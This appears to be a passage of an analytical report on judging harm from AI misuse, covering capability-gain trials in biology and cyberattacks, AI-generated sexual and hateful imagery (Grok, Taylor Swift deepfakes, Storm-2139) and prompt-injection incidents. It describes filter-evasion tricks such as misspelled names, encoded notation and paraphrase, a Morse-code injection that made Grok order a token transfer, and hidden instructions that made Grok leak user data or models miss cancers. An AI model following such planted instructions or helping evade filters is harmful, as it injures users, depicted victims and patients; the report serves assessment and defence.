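Measuring capability gain requires comparing people who have the output with people who don't. Suppose researchers give a difficult but harmless repair job to three groups of 100 novices. Ten succeed with search engines and textbooks, 16 succeed when they can also use a model that anyone can download, and 18 succeed with answers from a jailbroken commercial model.

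The jailbroken model's gain is 8 percentage points over search engines and textbooks, but only 2 points over what anyone can download. If 20 novices would have succeeded with the commercial model without the jailbreak, its capability loss is (20 − 18) / 20, or 10%. The model has kept 90% of its usefulness but adds very little to the free alternative. Conversely, a model that loses a third of its accuracy may still be far better than anything else the attacker can get.

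Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures what AI adds to older sources of information, while the second comes closer to measuring what one jailbreak of one model adds. A reported gain can't be interpreted unless the report names the alternative it was measured against. Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks also scores capability gain, as a later section explains.

### Trials in laboratory biology

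The best evidence on capability gain comes from randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory up to that time. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates the help an attacker could have got from them using a jailbreak that did not reduce their accuracy.

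AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey of 77 skilled forecasters and experts, whose predictions had been 27% with AI and 12% without.

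So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favoured AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the gain at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

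The trial excluded much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. The participants also weren't experts, so the trial didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice had also held participants back. The low success rate had at first seemed to show that practical skill was the main obstacle. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The paper looked at a step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people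 with AI as having requested the right materials, but only 29 of them went on to use the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% suggested by the original count. An average novice's rate is probably lower than 41%, because people who choose the right materials may also be more careful in the lab. AI models also made consequential mistakes in 2025 that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the 2026 models no longer make. An assessor therefore can't use the trial to determine how much a current model would help.

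Good scores on written tests are a poor substitute for such a trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones.

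Newer evaluations don't necessarily fill the gap. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model has to predict the results of experiments, invent methods of analysis and run a simulated laboratory. These tests measure what the model can do alone and don't account for the difficulties a novice would have at a real bench. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running new trials every six months and starting to pilot ways to study how much AI helps experts. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

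### Novices working at a computer

AI made a much larger difference when the work was done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, each worked either only with AI or only without it.

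After adjustment for differences between participants and questions, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. The researchers' figure of 4.16 for this improvement is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the comparison was unequal because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many participants didn't make full use of them.

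On one benchmark, AI gave no advantage: the average score was 0.58 without it and 0.53 with it. The participants had received the published paper the task depended on, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that AI might have helped if they had needed to search for it. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this benchmark and the models refused some requests, but it fits the idea that much of the gain from AI comes from finding the right source.

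Of the people who had AI, 89.6% wrote nothing to indicate that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty. The models may still have refused some requests, but the figure suggests that people may not need an encoded prompt to get help with much dangerous biology. If a model would answer the same question in plain language, the answer may help an attacker a great deal, but encoding the prompt didn't add to that help.

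### Trials of cyberattacks

A trial by the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute had results similar to those in the laboratory. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three practice attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half could use AI models released in 2025. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

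Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with a technical background. Novices who finished it with AI were also 2.2 times as fast as those who finished without it. These differences were generally not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps because it gave them the basic skills and the motivation to continue.

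Refusals slowed people down but did not stop them. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of this group needed three or more follow-up messages. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as a loss of efficiency. A trial of a model with its safeguards on may therefore understate how much a successful jailbreak would help.

The trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), members of the same team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real knowledge of cyberattacks into their instructions and intervened only when programs stalled.

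This was a demonstration with no control group, so it doesn't measure a capability gain in the strict sense. The target systems were vulnerable, and nobody tried to detect or stop the attack. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be helping defenders, which such tests leave out. But a novice who can hand the whole job to an agent no longer needs to understand instructions, so a chat log with poor advice is weak evidence of safety if the same user had access to an agent.

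### Is the information available anyway?

People often dismiss a jailbroken answer by saying that the information was available anyway. This objection should be taken seriously, because models learn largely from published text, so most of what they know about weapons, drugs or hacking must be in public books, papers and forums. People who want more help can also download a model and remove its refusals, without needing ciphers. Nikolić and colleagues, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), acknowledge that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same capability from an internet search.

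The hardest parts of an attack may also have little to do with information. Attackers need materials, money, practical skill and the willingness to hurt people, which text can't supply. In the laboratory trial, people using the best AI models of the time without classifiers did no better on the main measure than people using a search engine. Developers who treat every such answer as a catastrophe also end up blocking nurses, chemistry students and security engineers who ask similar questions for good reasons, while a determined attacker looks for the information elsewhere.

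Published information can still be hard for a novice to use. They have to find the right sources among many wrong ones, notice when they contradict each other, and adapt the instructions to the equipment at hand. Models can do much of this work. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, participants without AI could use the whole internet but got only about 5% of the problems right. The share of responses with corrections of serious errors was 37 percentage points higher with AI, the clearest difference apart from longer and more orderly answers. Explanation and research by the participants themselves didn't change significantly. These comparisons come from an AI system that read the responses, and the 37-point estimate is very imprecise (the range is 6 to 67 points), but it suggests that AI gives help a textbook can't.

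Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe. Their argument rests on expert judgement rather than a trial, but the reanalysis of the laboratory trial partly supports it, because some failures that had looked like clumsiness began with the wrong choice of materials.

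The objection that the information is already public is stronger for some answers than for others. A general account of how something works usually adds little, because an encyclopaedia has it too. The objection is much weaker when the model has identified why an attempt failed, reconciled conflicting sources or adapted a plan to the user's circumstances. As freely available models improve, the gain from jailbreaking a commercial model shrinks, even though the public is in more danger than before. A small capability gain is therefore a reason to worry less about that particular jailbreak, but it doesn't measure the overall risk of the attack.

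### Judging a single answer

Assessors can't run a trial for each incident, but an expert can make a rough comparison. The expert starts from what the user evidently knew, searches ordinary sources for the same help for a fixed time, say two hours, and notes how much of the answer turned up. The search should cover the specific details that make the answer useful, because finding the general topic shows very little. Experts can search more easily than novices because of what they already know, so a failed search is strong evidence that the output added help, while a successful one is only moderate evidence that it didn't.

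If the expert finds nine tenths of an answer on one public page, the user's gain is probably small unless the missing tenth is the critical step. If the same nine tenths is spread over a dozen pages, some of them wrong, the model has selected and corrected the information, and a novice could gain a great deal. The rest of the conversation also matters, because a user who reports a problem and receives a fix has had help that a search of the original topic would not reveal.

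The help a correct answer gives depends on the user's skill. The same answer may save an expert a little time, be unusable to a beginner, and allow someone in between to complete a task they couldn't before. If the user's skill isn't clear from the log, the assessor can report separate estimates of the gain for a novice and for a trained person.

Comparisons also need a date, because an estimate of what a novice can do without the output may be wrong within months. In April 2026, an AI agent took less than an hour to complete each of three practice attacks that most people using 2025 chatbots had failed to complete.

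## Sexual, hateful and abusive content: harm to people depicted and people exposed

Capability gain is almost useless for judging the severity of a fake sexual photograph or a racist cartoon, because nobody has to find materials or follow instructions before the harm occurs. Seeing the picture, or learning that other people have seen it, is enough to harm the victim.

A sexual image need not be accurate to cause harm, since people who know it is fake may still share it to humiliate someone. AI Forensics, a European non-governmental organisation, argues in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that the harm is real whether or not the image is "fake". Realism still matters, because a convincing fake can also deceive an employer or a partner, who then treats the victim as if the scene had happened.

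An assessor of this material needs to establish who the output hurts, how it reaches them, and which aggravating factors apply. The main ones are identifiability, age, realism, spread, permanence and intent, and their importance varies with the kind of abuse.

### Sexual images of real adults

The victim is the adult whose likeness the image shows. Victims may learn of the image from a message sent by the attacker, a search for their own name, or a colleague who has seen it, though some never find out.

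Most evidence about the effects comes from research on image-based sexual abuse, a broader category that covers making or sharing any nude or sexual image without consent. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) summarises interviews by McGlynn and colleagues (2021) with 75 participants. The harms went beyond immediate distress to "social rupture", isolation and "existential threat". Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, reports effects on victims' health, social lives and economic opportunities, and says that many become consumed by trying to get an image out of circulation. This evidence shows how severe the harm can be, but not how often it is that severe. Because the research also covers genuine images, it doesn't show whether fake images do less harm on average than genuine ones.

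How easily the victim can be identified usually matters most. A name in the caption, a tattoo or a familiar room may be enough, even without a face. It also matters who recognises the victim. A picture may do more damage to a private person if 15 colleagues see it than if thousands of strangers scroll past it.

Explicitness is a weaker guide to severity. AI Forensics points out that images that put a woman in a bikini or remove a Muslim woman's hijab also cause harm, though neither would rank high on a scale of nudity.

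Copies of non-consensual sexual content prolong the harm. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), who reported such content to the social network X. Reports of non-consensual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got content removed quickly. An unshared image does less harm, but it can still leak. In a US survey by Brigham and colleagues (2024), participants strongly opposed both creating and sharing such images.

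### Sexual material involving children

When the person in a sexual image is or appears to be a child, the assessor should treat the case as grave before weighing how explicit or realistic the image is. The victim may be a child whose ordinary photograph somebody altered. The child may receive the picture from classmates, or from an attacker who uses it for blackmail. The case is worse if the child is very young, if people at the child's school can recognise them, or if the attacker is someone the child trusts.

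An image may also show a child who doesn't exist. Lawfare explains that such material is illegal almost everywhere. It adds that the US Constitution protects purely virtual images unless they are obscene, but that nearly all sexually explicit images of children are obscene. An assessor usually can't tell whether a generated face came from a real photograph, and should pass the case on for reporting without first trying to find out.

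Some of the best-known recent figures concern Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posts images publicly on X. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, and found 101 sexualised images of children, or about 0.5%. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total number of images as 4.6 million, which implies roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X.

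AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher figure of 2%, but this counts all images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing. A Google model estimated their ages. Such estimates are useful for measuring a problem, but in a single case any real doubt about age is a reason to treat the person as a child.

### Targeted harassment

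In targeted harassment, the attacker picks a particular victim and may send sexual, hateful or merely insulting material to the victim or to people whose opinion the victim cares about. In AI Forensics' sample of requests to Grok, 95% of the posts that mentioned the chatbot were replies to other people's posts. A woman could therefore find an altered photograph of herself directly under the original, where her followers would see it too.

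Sexual images made to attack someone can also harm people they don't depict. In Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*, Omny Miranda Martone, founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, says that people use sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) to silence public figures, especially women of colour in politics. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* describes groups on 4chan, an anonymous message board, who watched courtroom livestreams and made fake nude images of women who testified. If such attacks deter other women from testifying, they also damage the courts.

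Repetition and threats make harassment worse. One insulting picture may be trivial, but 200 of them, or one that includes the victim's address, can make a person afraid to leave the house. An assessor should therefore gather everything the attacker has aimed at the victim before rating any of it.

### Hate speech

Hate speech harms members of the group it attacks, and it can harm even those who never see it by leading others to mistreat them. It spreads mostly through public posts and forums. Because it doesn't have to identify anyone, it may harm each person less than targeted harassment does, but it can harm a very large number of people. A call for violence is worse than an insult, and either is worse when posted on a local mosque's or synagogue's page just after an attack. Realism matters for a different reason here, because a fabricated photograph of a member of a minority committing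 a crime may persuade people whom a crude cartoon wouldn't.

Attackers were rewording prompts to get hateful pictures before the best-known cases involving sexual images. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) found that Microsoft's Bing Image Creator consistently refused prompts containing an obvious Nazi term but often accepted more specialised terms from the same history. The filter evidently recognised some words and not others, so attackers did not need a cipher.

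AI Forensics also found Nazi and ISIS propaganda among Grok's images in January 2026, and noted that France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of such material. The severity of the harm depends on how someone uses an image, so it can't be judged from a symbol alone. A history teacher and a recruiter for an extremist group might obtain nearly the same picture for different purposes.

### Abuse shown to an unsuspecting user

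Some people come across abusive content that they didn't ask for and that doesn't depict them, for example when they open a trending topic, read the replies to a friend's post, or ask a chatbot a harmless question. When fake images of Taylor Swift spread in 2024, a phrase about them became a trending topic on X in some regions, which promoted the images to people who may only have wanted to know what had happened.

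A single unpleasant picture will usually do an adult little lasting harm. Children are more likely to be harmed, and Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that Grok accepts users from the age of 13 and does little to check their age. The harm may also be greater for people who have survived similar abuse and for those whose job is to look at such material all day. Fontana and colleagues gave all 2,643 conversations that their software had flagged to one annotator, so that others would not have to read them. This meant they could not compare that person's judgements on the full set with anyone else's.

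### Altered names and the Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread across X. One post got more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts, and stayed up for about 17 hours. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to 4chan, where users had made a game of trying to get past the filters on image generators. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), the users had held daily contests for weeks to find words and phrases that would get past them.

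VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* cites a report by the news site 404 Media that users could get sexually suggestive images from Microsoft's Designer by slightly misspelling a celebrity's name and avoiding sexual terms. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* adds that when 404 Media tried this with another actress, Designer refused her ordinary name but accepted an altered version. A member of a Telegram group had recommended the same kind of alteration for Swift's name before the images went viral.

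This trick probably produced the images on X, but that has not been proven. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, and which had the same images a day before they flooded X. Platformer treats as settled that Designer made them. But Microsoft said it had found no evidence of this, and OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model powered Designer, said the images hadn't come from ChatGPT or its API.

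The harm to Swift is the same whichever tool made the images. Identifying the tool matters more for other possible victims, because a misspelling that works for one famous name will probably work for others. Graphika noted that Swift was not the public figure this 4chan community targeted most.

### Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 provides more direct evidence of disguise, though only from one side of the case. In July 2024, Microsoft noticed someone using a customer's stolen access code to make sexual images of celebrities, and that December it sued ten unidentified people. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and users made the images. The network also provided detailed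 instructions for producing prohibited content.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the software tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting prompts, which can happen when a prompt contains words that trigger the filters. It alleges that the software also reported when the system had rejected a prompt, so the group could learn which wordings failed. In May 2025, Microsoft described two ways users got round the filters. They replaced letters and words with technical notation, which is encoding in the strict sense. When the filters rejected prompts for celebrities, they described the celebrities' physical appearance instead, which is ordinary paraphrase.

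The network allegedly made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. Encoding was a documented part of the method, but Microsoft does not say how many of the images depended on altered text, and the users also needed stolen access codes to reach the service. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say how much of the harm would have occurred without encoding.

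Selling access can increase the harm because it lets people who couldn't have built the tools make such images. The software could also remove the hidden data that marks an image as AI-made, which makes it harder for a victim to prove that a picture is fake. Three of the seven unnamed users in the amended complaint gained access but apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's rules, so membership of the network is not evidence that someone harmed a particular person. Microsoft left the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings to avoid exposing the victims again.

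### Grok, where plain requests were enough

In the largest of these cases, users needed to disguise their prompts the least. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest in the chatbot's image editing rose sharply. Conger and colleagues report that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also counted images of men and children, estimated just over three million sexualised images in eleven days.

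Encoded prompts can't explain the scale of the abuse, because simple requests were enough. AI Forensics, which collected its sample between 25 December and 1 January, states that users "did not need to circumvent the system". Some people did disguise their requests. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz's (2026) audit of 43 incidents, which identified substitute terms for evading Grok's safeguards.

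The product's design is a better explanation. Fontana and colleagues describe how an attacker once had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph, make the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. On X, one public reply to somebody's post could do all of this. The Grok estimates are far higher than the figures for Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. However, videos and still images aren't equivalent, and neither Grok estimate is a count of victims, because one person may appear in many images and some people asked for pictures of themselves.

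X limited image generation to paying users in early January and later announced a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The abuse continued at a lower level. Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 (3.05%), a user had explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person pictured. Because this category is narrower than minimal attire, comparing these percentages with the January figures can't establish how far the abuse had fallen. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such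 images were still available later in the year.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3% of the cases. Users targeted a single person in about 86% of the conversations, and roughly 81% of the targets looked feminine. The software classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but that figure is very rough because its labels for people's public roles were right only 52% of the time when checked.

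### What content-severity levels measure

Developers often grade abusive content automatically. Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a moderation product called Azure AI Content Safety. According to the complaint, Azure's filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate content in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Customers can choose which levels to block, separately for prompts and outputs. An optional classifier labels each prompt as a jailbreak or not, so a log may record the jailbreak separately from the content.

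Levels of this kind help sort thousands of outputs, so that an explicit threat reaches a reviewer before a rude joke. But the assessor should grade the decoded text. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters on eight languages, and although they can work in others, they may label a cipher "safe" only because they can't decode it.

Decoding a prompt doesn't supply the missing facts about the victim. Fontana and colleagues found that many edits looked innocent on their own and became sexual only in combination, or when applied to a particular photograph. A text-only filter will miss this. A filter that also examines the image can detect nudity, but not whether the person consented or who received the picture. The SceneJailEval grader adapts its criteria to the type of content, but it also assesses only the request and the reply.

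Human reviewers have some of the same trouble. Three people who independently labelled 200 of the Grok conversations agreed substantially, with a kappa of about 0.73. They disagreed over whether an image was intimate, whether it showed a real person, and whether the original and the result showed the same person.

Microsoft also monitors for patterns of abuse, including how often a customer's prompts produce harmful content and how severe that content is. This should help catch a persistent attacker. But the system tracks customers rather than victims, so if ten accounts each made one mild image of the same woman, it would probably record ten minor incidents.

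How well a person is protected also depends on how famous they are. Azure rewrites prompts partly to reduce risks from depictions of public figures, and OpenAI has said that ChatGPT declines requests that name one. VentureBeat reports that critics of Microsoft's changes to Designer worry that protections for celebrities may still allow fakes of less famous people. A filter for public figures' names does not block a private person's name, whether or not the user disguises the spelling.

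### Two cases rated

Both of these cases are invented, and the levels are estimates of what a filter like Azure's would return.

In one case, an employee uploads a colleague's photograph to an image generator and asks it to change her clothes, misspelling a few words to get past the filter. The result is mildly sexual and looks real. The employee posts it in the team's group chat just before a meeting the colleague is due to lead. In another case, a user sends an encoded prompt to get an explicit story about two fictional adults, reads it alone and deletes it.

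| | The colleague's photograph | The fictional story |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the decoded request | Safe or low | High |
| Level of the output | Low or medium | High |
| Identifiability | Everyone in the chat knows her | No real person |
| Age | Adult | Adult characters |
| Realism | Could pass for a photograph | Obviously fiction |
| Spread | The whole team | The user only |
| Permanence | Copies may remain on several phones | Deleted, apart from any log |
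| Intent | To humiliate | Private reading |
| **Severity of the harm** | **Serious** | **Minimal** |

Severity levels based on the text rank the two cases in the wrong order. The first request reads like an ordinary instruction about clothing, and no filter can detect that the recipients work with the woman. The second has hurt nobody, although it breaks many services' rules and shows that an encoded prompt got through, which the developer will want to fix.

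If the user gives one character a neighbour's full name and posts the story through her door, the harm goes from minimal to serious, but the level stays at high because the sexual wording is the same. The level is correct in both versions because it measures how explicit the text is. An assessor can use it to decide which items to read first, then base the severity rating on what happened to the victim.

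If it is safe and the victim is willing, the assessor should ask her how the image has affected her. She may say that it has reached her family or that she has stopped going to work, neither of which will be in the log. If nobody yet knows how far the image has spread, the assessor should record that and revisit the rating when more is known.

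## Hidden instructions that turn an assistant against its user

The employee in the last example knew what the altered photograph would do to the colleague. In a prompt injection, the person using the AI system has usually done nothing wrong and may never find out about the attack. The harm falls on the user or someone the user's system affects, such as a patient or the other side in a lawsuit.

### How planted text becomes a loss

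Hidden instructions cause harm only when four things happen. An attacker plants text in something the system will read, the model treats it as an instruction, the system gives a false answer or takes an action, and someone suffers a loss as a result.

Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to summarise an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden text that substitutes a different bank account. If the assistant ignores the text, there is no loss. If the false account number gets into the summary, the clerk may still notice that it differs from last month's. Even if the clerk pays, the bank may recover the money. The same hidden text can cost the company nothing or the full value of the invoice, so an assessor needs to know how far the attack got.

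Instructions can be hidden without a cipher. For example, tiny white text on a white page is hidden from a human reader, but software reads it as easily as any other text.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a message in Morse code to take 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB from a digital wallet assigned to Grok. The theft also involved Bankrbot, an automated service from the company Bankr that manages cryptocurrency wallets and carries out orders people post on X in ordinary English.

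Grok and Bankrbot had interacted before. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that in March 2025 an X user invited Grok to name a new token that Bankr's tool would create. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot (DRB), the largest of 17 tokens whose creation led Bankr's developers to stop Bankrbot from responding to Grok's commands.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account of the theft. The attacker posted the Morse code on X, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send the tokens. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order from the wallet's owner and made the transfer. The attacker did not need the wallet's private keys, the secret codes that normally authorise a payment.

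Two permissions made this possible. The wallet held a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that reportedly gave it wider powers to transfer funds. Bankrbot was also acting on Grok's replies again. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the bot had ignored those replies to stop one AI system from passing malicious instructions to another. The developers left this protection out when they rewrote the software. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

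The accounts disagree about how the wallet got its wider powers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker activated them by giving Grok's wallet the membership token. CryptoSlate says the attacker found such a token already in the wallet, and it doesn't treat the token as the whole explanation. If BeInCrypto is right, the attacker could increase the wallet's powers just by sending it a token.

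It is also unclear what the attacker asked Grok to do. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the user allegedly asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot. In CryptoSlate's version, the decoded text already contained the tag and the payment order, so Grok only had to translate it publicly. The attacker's message has disappeared from X, and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

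OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the loss to a malfunction in how the AI interpreted the input. CryptoSlate calls it a failure of control. That explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because translating Morse code is ordinary for a chatbot and would have caused no loss if Bankrbot hadn't been ready to carry out commands.

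### How much was lost, and by whom

BeInCrypto puts the tokens' value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The estimates may differ partly because the token's price changed. None of them is the amount the attacker received, which could have been lower if selling so many tokens at once pushed the price down.

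0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community. At the reported values, that 20% was worth $30,000 to $40,000. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept some DRB as an informal "bug bounty", a payment for finding a security flaw. The DRB Task Force, which disputed Bankr's account, called the whole affair theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details.

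The currency of the repayment is also uncertain. The attacker quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and linked funds were later "returned or converted", according to the AI Incident Database. If the attacker repaid in another currency, 80% of the dollar value may not equal 80% of the tokens.

It is unclear who owned the money. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. The company said that whoever controls Grok's account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys to it. But BeInCrypto reports that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. The direct loss therefore fell on a wallet that apparently nobody was managing.

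Other DRB holders may also have lost money. The AI Incident Database lists them among those allegedly harmed, and a sudden sale of 3 billion tokens could have lowered the price. But neither BeInCrypto nor CryptoSlate reports whether the price fell, or by how much.

If 3 billion DRB were worth $174,000, a hypothetical holder of a million DRB had $58 worth. Selling during a 20% dip would have lost that holder $11.60, while waiting for the price to recover would have avoided the loss. Harm to other holders is plausible but unmeasured. Measuring it would require the token's price before and after the theft, the prices of similar tokens over the same hours, and the number of people who sold during any dip.

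### A demonstration of data theft

The encrypted web page mentioned in the opening section also targeted Grok, but it was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes how a user asks Grok to summarise a page containing encrypted instructions. Grok runs code to decrypt the instructions and then follows them, apparently because it treats the output of its own code as more reliable than text from an unknown website. The instructions tell Grok to collect information about the user and send it to a server the attacker controls.

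The information was the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and everything they had typed in the conversation. Grok didn't request confirmation or display a warning. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click anything, but they do have to ask Grok to read the page.

The first three items would do most people little harm. The typed messages could be much more damaging, as Adversa AI's demonstration illustrated with a conversation about the user's health. A user who had asked only for a recipe would have little to worry about, but one who had described an illness, an affair or a plan to leave a violent partner could be in serious trouble. Adversa AI's headline refers to "chat histories", but its technical description covers only the current conversation, so an assessor shouldn't assume that an attacker would get all of a victim's past chats.

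Adversa AI says the attack's success rate varies between systems and over time. The company sells software to protect AI agents and advertises it in the same article, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. However, Ars Technica also reported in *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) that Grok was still leaking the data at publication.

Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August. It reproduced the attack on 19 August and published its findings the next day, still without a reply. No one appears to have publicly confirmed a fix since then.

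The theft and the demonstration should be recorded differently. In May, an attacker stole money through a vulnerability that Bankr says it has fixed. In August, researchers demonstrated a vulnerability in a publicly available product, but they didn't show that any criminal had used it, and they withheld the text needed to copy the attack.

The lack of known victims is only slightly reassuring, because a person whose conversation Grok has sent to a stranger may never notice. By contrast, anyone can look up a cryptocurrency transfer on a public ledger, and Bankrbot announced this one. xAI could search for leaked conversations itself, if it keeps logs that are detailed enough.

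### False answers about patients

Some hidden instructions cause harm by changing what an assistant tells a doctor. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, using images of confirmed, easily visible cancers from 18 patients. They used three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. The researchers asked four AI models to describe the images and added instructions to report that the organ looked healthy.

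The researchers put the instructions in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before it. Some of the writing in the images was large and clear, and some was so small or so close to the background colour that a busy doctor would probably overlook it. They made 594 attacks in total. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Cancers missed without hidden instructions | Cancers missed with them |
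|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

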